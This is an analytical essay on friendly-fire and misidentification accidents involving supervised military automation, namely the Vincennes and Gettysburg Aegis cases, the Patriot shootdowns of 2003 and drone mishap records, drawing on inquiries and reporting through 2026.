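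The official inquiry ruled out a mix-up because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but Dotterway's account concerns the airliner's old number, 4474. The tapes give this account some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator looked up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380. But the other aircraft was 110 miles away, which anyone reading the whole entry should have noticed.

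These explanations are compatible, although Ding reports that later studies favoured information overload and awkward displays over scenario fulfilment as an explanation. A bad display only makes a misreading easier, and a crew that expected an airliner would have been more likely to question a report that the aircraft was diving at them.

### The inquiry and its critics

The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor.

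Fogarty nevertheless concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. He judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the gun battle and let an airliner fly into it. He also wrote that there are no "flawless" operations in combat.

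Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. Crowe thought it probably hadn't settled the decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal. He issued a letter of censure to the air defence officer, Commander Lustig. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* also reports that Lustig failed to verify the information he passed to the captain. The secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice, and the inquiry led to no other punishment.

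Critics have since argued that the inquiry focused too much on Rogers and too little on how Aegis was developed. Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the inquiry's 153-page report and none to RCA. RCA had written a requirements document and sent it to the Navy, whose representatives discussed it with the company in one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors finished their interviews on Aegis testing before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced the interviews. The auditors found that RCA's test site was on land and could not fire missiles. In tests at sea, crews could often guess when a mock attack would come and from where.

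Bode and Watts attribute the accident to the difficulty of combining human and machine work at such speed, not simply to the crew trusting the machine too little. This is a fair description, but it does not explain why the captain of the *Sides*, which had access to the same data, correctly judged the aircraft harmless, or why some of the ship's crew recognised it as an airliner. Their task was easier, though, because the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for her.

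### The *Gettysburg* fires on its own side

On the night of 21 December 2024, jets from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group of ships, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning the strike, and members of its combat information centre did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return.

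The equipment that might have made up for this was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the most detailed public account of the Navy's investigation, describes repeated failures of the ship's IFF equipment and weeks of trouble with Link 16, the data link that helps a ship keep track of friendly aircraft. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening.

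Several more things then went wrong at nearly the same time. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges. The crew had to reduce radar coverage for a helicopter landing on the cruiser, and coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the shooting. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. According to The Aviationist, the watch in the combat information centre was changing over. TWZ reported that the sailors on duty during the shootdown did not know that the IFF equipment had failed.

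The crew believed all the American aircraft had landed. When jets approached the carrier, they appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. This was plausible because the group had already shot down two such missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The *Gettysburg* fired two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed an F/A-18F that was coming in to land after refuelling other jets. Its two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The crew of a second jet accelerated and were ready to eject, but the second missile passed about 100 feet behind them. The cruiser also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

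Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the group's staff noticed that one of the supposed missiles had a friendly marking. Even so, the officer supervising the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reported.

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. The Navy had removed Hodges from command in January 2025. It has not said what other penalties it imposed.

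### Testing the theories

Perrow's theory fits much of the *Vincennes* case. A stray radio reply, a late flight, a gun battle and a reused track number were each manageable, but no designer is likely to have considered them together, and the crew had little time to make sense of them. Ding objects that some of these events were predictable, and that a computer that renumbers an aircraft should at least alert the operator. He is right, but correcting one problem would not necessarily have prevented the accident. Crowe pointed out that without the false code the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have treated it the same way.

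The *Gettysburg* accident involved a similar run of coincidences, but investigators found that many people could have prevented it, which counts against calling it inevitable. The accident fits high reliability theory better. On the carriers the Berkeley researchers studied, even the lowest-ranking sailor could halt flight operations on seeing a danger. In the Red Sea, trained officers heard a pilot ask them to stop shooting and gave no order for minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake.

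High reliability theory fits the 1988 case less well. The *Vincennes* had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, and Rogers had great confidence in his team. Despite these ratings, the ship had missed two exercises for the Gulf because it left early, and the air warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying for the post. But a commander reading the formal record would have expected this crew to be reliable.

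Practical drift explains part of both accidents. Rogers had reorganised his combat information centre for the Gulf so that his most trusted air defence officer sat beside him. The change was sensible, but it reduced the air warfare coordinator to little more than a console operator and gave the trusted officer a radio to handle as well, which removed a check on what the captain heard. In the *Gettysburg* case, investigators quoted by Task & Purpose described "ineffective communication and informality" between the commanders. As over Iraq in 1994, each unit assumed that the others were doing something they were not. But neither arrangement had lasted long, and Snook's theory is about habits that develop over months or years.

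The best evidence for Ding's theory is Jaffe's rejected indicator, a specific improvement that a former user proposed more than a decade before it was needed. The *Gettysburg* offers more ambiguous support. The Navy found that the software problem affecting IFF extended across the fleet, so one crew had not caused it. But public accounts do not trace the problem to a decision in the original requirements, and officials praised contractors for correcting Aegis software quickly, whereas Ding's theory would predict slow and expensive repairs.

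### What changed in 36 years

The Navy learned from the *Vincennes*. Bode and Watts describe a seven-year research project that led to changes in the Aegis displays. Fogarty had asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically. The published findings on the *Gettysburg* contain no sign that its crew misread an altitude or picked up a reply from the wrong aircraft.

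Comparing the two cases, an analyst interviewed by American Homefront Project (2025) said that what appears on the screen can be deceptive. This fits 2024 better, because in 1988 the consoles showed the correct altitude and crew members reported a different one, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s screens did not identify friendly jets. Better displays address misreporting like that in 1988, but they do little to identify jets if the data never arrive.

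Crowe wanted officers to confirm any important report that arrived just before the captain fired. That advice was harder to preserve than an improvement to the displays, because every new crew has to learn to question such reports, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew had little chance to practise with the rest of the group.

Both ships also went into action with known faults. In 1988 these included the missing altitude indicator and the unrealistic tests. The *Gettysburg*'s operators knew that their identification equipment often failed, but the crew did not properly report the failures to their superiors, and the group's staff left them largely unaddressed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group. Any process that accepts hazards one at a time can miss their combined risk. A ship can sail with unreliable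 IFF if the data link works, or with a poor data link if the crew has trained with the air wing, but the *Gettysburg* had all three problems at once.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. That is close to the $60 million at which it valued another F/A-18F, which the *Truman* lost in May 2025. The cost seems a small reason to have delayed a repair, although the Navy may not have known how widespread the fault was until the shootdown.

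The Pentagon withdrew even a letter of censure after the Vincennes killed 290 civilians, but the Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain within weeks of an accident that killed nobody. Some of this difference may be justified, because Rogers was under fire from gunboats and his staff had given him false reports, and standards may have risen since. Still, Perrow thought harm to bystanders should be harder to accept, and the Navy was more forgiving when the victims were foreign airline passengers than when they were its own aircrew.

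### People ordered both launches

In both cases people, not Aegis, selected the targets and ordered the launches. The accidents are therefore evidence about supervised automation, where machines supply the information and people decide, and do not show how a fully autonomous weapon would behave.

Whether the machine would have held fire on the airliner, as Fogarty's remark about the data might suggest, depends on the rule it was following. If officers had set it to attack any unidentified aircraft that flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings, it would have fired on Flight 655 too. If they had also required the aircraft to be descending, it would have held fire, but it would also have let through a real attacker that stayed high. On the *Gettysburg*, an automatic setting would have started with the same "unknown" contacts as the crew. People elsewhere in the group knew that American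 jets were still returning, and a human watch could at least have asked them.

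## Patriot missiles and friendly fire in 2003 and since

On both Aegis ships, people knowingly gave an order to fire. In Iraq on 2 April 2003, a US Army officer gave an order meant only as preparation, but a Patriot missile launched automatically and killed an American pilot. Patriot missiles had destroyed a British jet less than two weeks earlier.

### How Patriot classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a van from which two people run an engagement. A computer classifies objects on the radar as types such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. It uses each object's speed, location, flight path and electronic emissions, and whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The results appear as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew see the computer's conclusion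 first and have to look further for the evidence.

Crews choose between two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer ranks the threats and a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode the battery fires at any track that meets its criteria unless someone stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In either mode an operator can abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk to stop a warhead, but Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot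 in the late 1970s, thought its automatic logic was too brittle to handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably in that setting.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception. The Army came out of that war very confident in Patriot and then reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2002, its guidance made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

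For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to defend against ballistic missiles. The batteries had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no answer and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Tornado was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war.

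The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. Whoever planned the return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they had poor information about nearby air traffic.

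The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested its encrypted code, Mode 4, before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the equipment responded to any query during the mission. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing cause, although a complete power failure would have disabled Mode 1 as well.

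The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a decision time of less than ten seconds, but that figure appears in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the crew did not think the Tornado was one. The board's estimate is probably better because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

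The crew had completed their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats rather than those Iraq could pose, and it did not prepare them to recognise a false alarm. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in perceived self-defence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

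### The F-16 that attacked a battery

The next day a US Air Force F-16 pilot did fire an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The pilot apparently believed that the battery was Iraqi. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot had done the right thing. IFF was little use here because it identifies aircraft and does not tell a pilot whose radar is on the ground. Once a radar has locked on to an aircraft, the pilot may also have only seconds before a missile follows.

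By then, Patriot radars had locked on to a number of allied aircraft, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Their crews had to manoeuvre violently, release chaff to confuse the radar and call controllers to get the battery to stop. After the F-16 incident, one pilot remarked that there was now one fewer radar to target them.

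### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode, so a battery could keep tracking and classifying targets without firing at them.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks". The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The officer either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

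In Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it, switched on its own seeker as it approached. There was no ballistic missile there, and the seeker instead found an F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official finding was that two batteries had mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right, the state of White's IFF equipment hardly mattered, because the battery fired at a track that was not his aircraft.

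Once the order had gone out, the crews' only remaining chance was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not doing so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The official summary said that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but did not explain how. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

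Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that it had trained Patriot officers mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other air traffic had deteriorated.

### What the 25 per cent counts

*Machine Failing*, citing Scharre, uses the common statistic that friendly fire made up 25 per cent of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That figure includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot fired nothing and was the target. The percentage is lower in Hawley's count of launches by US units and very different in a count of flights.

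| What the figure counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly fire incidents, including the attack on the battery | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Patriot engagements that destroyed a friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights that Patriot shot down | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005% |

The second and third rows describe the same two accidents. These make up a high share of engagements mainly because Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, about one for every 4,500 friendly flights. If Iraq had fired 200 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 1 per cent of engagements. To reach 1 per cent with only nine real targets, Patriot could have shot down no more than one friendly flight in 450,000, compared with the actual rate of about one in 20,500.

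The third row is more relevant to a pilot, but it understates the danger near a battery because many of the 41,000 flights never came within range of one. Neither rate is precise, since both depend on two accidents.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly stopped every one, and prevented any damage or deaths. The panel also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly fire.

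The first was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it. The second was that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was that crews ran Patriot largely automatically and trusted it, which might suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

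The Army could have used Patriot with narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles and a crew trained on false alarms, and neither change would have let a ballistic missile through. A commander might consider the three deaths acceptable because one missile that Patriot failed to stop killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in 1991, but this compares Patriot with having no defence at all.

### Why supervision is hard

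In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army was asking people to do something they do badly.

Watching a machine that is nearly always right is tiring, and attention fades. After long success, operators also develop automation bias and stop making checks they would once have made. Because they no longer do the work themselves, their skills decline, and when something goes wrong they understand the situation less well and need time to catch up. Simulator practice helps only partly, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would have to step in. Automation therefore tends to increase the training a crew needs, whereas the Army had assumed it would reduce it.

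Patriot's design, training and staffing made these problems worse. Its developers left operators the tasks the computer could not handle, without checking whether people could do them. Training stressed drills that crews could learn by heart, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley concluded that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. This may have happened with the Tornado. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator approved an attack on a wrongly identified track while the system was in semi-automatic mode.

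Hawley's findings come largely from documents, interviews and watching crews train, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed. He was also confirming his own warning from a 1992 paper on the risks of automating air defence, but the early date helps his case because it rules out hindsight. In 2006 the Army tested new software intended to correct the problems of 2003, and simulated friendly fire of the same kind was still far too frequent. Hawley's team had observed that the test unit was badly trained, so the result does not show whether the software would have worked with a better crew.

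### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions, but Kahn and colleagues found that the two services used them differently. The Army relied on the computer and a small crew. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors and officers worked to identify a contact, even when the system could do it. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer.

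The difference shrinks when crews have no time to look. The same manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had received no correct reply. The Patriot crew made the same assumption about the Tornado.

More human involvement did not prevent the *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner, or the *Gettysburg* from firing on American jets. It did change where the mistakes arose, since people on the *Vincennes* misreported correct data, while the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification. The accidents have been too few, and their circumstances too different, to show which service's practice is safer. The Army nevertheless moved towards the Navy's model after 2003. It concluded that two people in a van were no longer enough, and tested a larger control centre for Patriot battalions, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

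### Normal accidents or known faults?

Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The Tornado shootdown seems to fit. A silent IFF failure, missing codes, missing radios, a poorly planned route and broad criteria combined within one minute, and probably nobody had listed that combination beforehand.

Ding disagrees, because people had known about the main faults for years. IFF had performed poorly in exercises. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor told crews about it in training. Ding blames a development process in which users had little say until the end. One early set of controls was so sensitive, Hawley told him, that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Pilots knew about the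 danger too. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named American Patriots as one of his main worries.

Hawley's experience helps reconcile the two views. He writes that specialists can predict quite well what kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not when or how often. Perrow was right that nobody could have foreseen the exact sequence that killed the Tornado's crew, but an official deciding whether to accept a risk does not need the exact sequence. Someone could have used the Army's own test results to write down the hazard "Patriot mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile", rate it as catastrophic and reduce it.

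Ding concedes that the F/A-18 case supports Perrow better, citing the ghost tracks, which developers would have had trouble discovering. The standby procedure is even stronger evidence. Commanders introduced it to make Patriot safer, but it meant that an ordinary order could also have a lethal effect. Closer contact between soldiers and programmers during development would not have exposed this danger, because the procedure was only days old.

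Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, given how little time and information they had. This is convincing for the F/A-18, where the launch followed directly from the order, but less so for the Tornado, because the British board thought that waiting would probably have saved it. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, but a crew that knew what weapons Iraq had could have judged that danger better.

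### What changed after 2003

After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded first by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews now needed specific permission for every launch, which might not come before a ballistic missile hit. The rule shifted risk from pilots to the people Patriot was defending. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so the rule did no harm, but the commanders could not have known that in advance. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

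The Army later added more oversight to the chain of people who approve a launch. It put situations like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But the training was not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one, and similar mistakes kept occurring in tests when events departed from the script.

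The British inquiry led to simpler remedies. It recommended, among other things, further study of how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and a review of doctrine to improve liaison and airspace coordination. The check and the warning would protect a crew whatever kind of air defence system they flew past.

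### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters. The losses show that friendly fire between allies remained a serious danger 23 years after the Tornado shootdown. Kuwait owns Patriot batteries, but Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the losses only to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean several weapons, so they are not evidence about Patriot or its automatic mode. One of the pilots who ejected was flying over Iran about a month later when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

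On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, in its first public explanation, the US military released a preliminary assessment that blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether they had hit it directly. The military's statement did not identify the type of aircraft responsible, so it does not show how far a computer was involved in choosing the target. A full investigation was under way.

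The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for attacks on US or allied forces by their own side. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed* (2026) quotes his reason: "There is nothing 'friendly' about so-called friendly fire."

The old term is odd, but it makes clear who was hit. The new term, "incorrect targeting", could equally describe an attack on the wrong house. It also draws attention to the final decision to attack, whereas the Tornado's crew died partly because of a silent transponder, a badly planned route and criteria written long before the war.

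## Drones: what changes when no crew is aboard

Patriot batteries killed all three people aboard the two jets they shot down in 2003. In September 2009, an armed American Reaper drone stopped responding to its remote crew and flew across Afghanistan, so US fighters shot it down as it neared Tajikistan. Commanders would have found it much harder to order this with a pilot aboard.

A crew on the ground flies each Reaper by radio and satellite link, and a person chooses its targets, so Reapers are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense. But their record shows how much more loss a military will accept when the crew is not aboard.

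The US system safety standard allows for this difference. If a fault has a 1 in 500 chance of bringing down a crewed aircraft during the aircraft's life, the risk is high and only the service's top acquisition official can accept it. Losing a Predator, an older drone that cost about $4 million, counts only as "critical" if nobody on the ground is in danger, so the same fault is a serious risk that a lower-ranking official can accept. A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, according to Lucas (2026) in *US War on Iran, Day 169*. That is above the standard's $10 million threshold for a catastrophic loss, so losing one is catastrophic even if nobody is in danger.

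### Mishap rates from Pioneer to Reaper

In 2003 a Pentagon study found that drones were crashing far more often than crewed aircraft. The early rates in the table come from the Defense Science Board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2004), and the later ones from *War zones*, a 2014 Washington Post investigation. Pioneer and Hunter were reconnaissance drones that the Marines and the Army used.

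| Aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | Up to about 2003 | 334 |
| Hunter | Up to about 2003 | 55 |
| Predator | Up to about 2003 | 32 |
| F-16 (crewed) | Published beside the three drones | 3 |
| Predator | First twelve years | 13.7 |
| Predator | About 2009–2013 | 4.79 |
| Reaper | About 2009–2013 | 3.17 |
| F-16 (crewed) | About 2009–2013 | 1.96 |
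| F-15 (crewed) | About 2009–2013 | 1.47 |

The Pioneer drone had a serious mishap about every 300 flight hours, while the F-16 had one about every 33,000. The drone rates were less certain because none of the three drone types had flown close to 100,000 hours.

Engines and propellers caused 37 per cent of drone mishaps, flight controls 25 per cent, human error 17 per cent and communications 11 per cent. Norris, who covered the study for Flight International, reported similar problems with Israel's tactical drones, so American crews were probably not the main cause. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon official responsible for drone planning, told Norris that "we have cut corners" in trying to make drones cheaper.

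Part of the gap came from comparing new aircraft with a mature one. When the Defense Science Board plotted mishap rates against total hours flown, the Predator's rate was falling along roughly the same line as the F-16's had. But the board warned that nobody was adequately addressing the Predator's known engine trouble or its landing accidents.

By 2011 the Predator was flying about 239,000 hours a year, three times as many as in 2007. *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* (Cowsert, 2012) cites Air Force analysts who credited the falling mishap rate to better pilot training and changes to the airframe. The Reaper also had backup systems like those of a crewed aircraft. Around 2010 the military doubled the cost threshold for a Class A mishap to $2 million, but this cannot explain most of the fall, since a destroyed aircraft counted as Class A whatever it cost.

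Automating landings, where many of the human errors occurred, made drones safer to fly. The Army required automatic take-off and landing for a new tactical drone because it had lost so many Hunter drones, and the Defense Science Board judged such systems reliable. But landing on a known runway is much easier to specify and test than choosing a target.

### The Washington Post's count

The Post counted 418 major crashes of large US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013, using more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records. Of those crashes, 194 were Class A, slightly more than half of them in Afghanistan and Iraq and almost a quarter in the United States. The Air Force's fighters and attack aircraft had almost as many major crashes in those years, but they flew far more hours.

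The Post identified four main problems. One was that pilots could not see well enough to avoid trouble, because cameras are a poor substitute for a cockpit window and most drones had no anti-collision equipment. Another was crew error, especially during landing. In at least five cases, a pilot switched off a Predator's stability system or never turned it on, and another pilot crashed without realising that the aircraft was upside down.

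Mechanical defects were the third problem. After a Reaper crashed in California in March 2009, investigators found that parts of a valve in its oil system were upside down, and that the manufacturer had designed the valve for industrial use, not for aircraft.

The last problem was the radio link, which failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of cases. A drone that loses contact is meant to circle until the link returns or fly home by itself. In July 2008 a ground station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan. Two circled as programmed until the power came back, but the third disappeared. This was a common-mode failure, because one power cut disconnected all three aircraft from their pilots. Crewed aircraft avoid this kind of failure because their pilots are on board.

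Some of the crash totals make drones look more dangerous than they are, because an aircraft that flies more hours will have more accidents even if each hour is no more dangerous. The Air Force bought 269 Predators, and 40 per cent of them had Class A crashes. But an officer in charge of Predators told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his small fleet was flying about ten times as many hours a year as a typical wing of 72 F-16s in combat.

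### Attritable aircraft

The Predator had one engine, one alternator and one propeller, and the failure of any of them would bring it down. Its maker, General Atomics, had left out backups to save money and weight. Frank Pace, who headed the company's aircraft business, told the Post that people had expected the enemy to shoot many Predators down, so "you don't want to put all this money into a redundant system".

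An aircraft is attritable if it is cheap enough that its owner expects and accepts its loss. Some drone programmes wrote the expected losses into their requirements. In 1994 the office developing high-altitude drones allowed its demonstration aircraft one loss per 2,000 flight hours (50 per 100,000). The Army's goal for its tactical drone was no more than one mechanical write-off per 1,200 hours (83 per 100,000). The Defense Science Board thought the reliability of a crewed aircraft was not worth the extra cost for many types of drone.

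A simple calculation shows when backup systems are worth their price. Assume, using invented figures, that a basic drone costs $4 million and that accidents destroy 30 per 100,000 flight hours. Backup systems raise the price to $6 million and reduce accidental losses to five. Both versions do the same work, the enemy shoots them down equally often, and each aircraft flies until something destroys it. The basic drone resembles the early Predator.

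| Per 100,000 flight hours | Basic drone | Drone with backups |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost with no enemy fire | $120 million | $30 million |
| Replacement cost if the enemy shoots down 45 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Replacement cost if the enemy shoots down 100 | $520 million | $630 million |

Backup systems save money when the enemy seldom shoots drones down, because each aircraft lasts long enough to benefit from them. Above 45 shootdowns per 100,000 flight hours, they cost more than they save, because the aircraft will soon be lost anyway. The Predator's designers planned for heavy enemy fire, but the Defense Science Board noted that the military mostly flew drones where it had already largely eliminated the enemy's air defences. If the figures above are roughly right, the Predator should have had backups.

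With 100 shootdowns, the basic design saves $110 million but has 25 more accidents. If each of those accidents killed a crew of two, 50 more people would die, and the saving would be $2.2 million per death. Few air forces would openly buy a crewed aircraft on those terms. With no one aboard, they can choose on price, as long as the extra crashes do not hit anyone on the ground.

### Losses in the war with Iran

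The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) counts 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in operations against Iran as of 5 October 2026. Forty-nine were uncrewed: at least 45 Reapers, three drones reported as MQ-1s (the Predator's designation) and one Triton, a large naval surveillance drone.

Despite the briefing's title, the list includes accidents, and some of the damaged aircraft have returned to service. The table groups the reported incidents by cause.

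| What happened | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Shot down or damaged in flight on combat missions | 5 | 3 |
| Damaged on the ground by Iranian attacks | 15 | – |
| Shot down by friendly fire over Kuwait | 3 | – |
| Destroyed deliberately by US forces during rescue operations | 6 | – |
| Crashes and other incidents with no enemy action reported | 3 | – |
| Cause not given, or a mixture of causes | – | 46 |
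| **Total** | **32** | **49** |

The worst accident involved two tanker aircraft in March. One crashed in Iraq, killing all six aircrew, and the other made an emergency landing. The Congressional Research Service gives a date and circumstances for almost every crewed loss, but for the Reapers it has only a total that unnamed officials gave to reporters.

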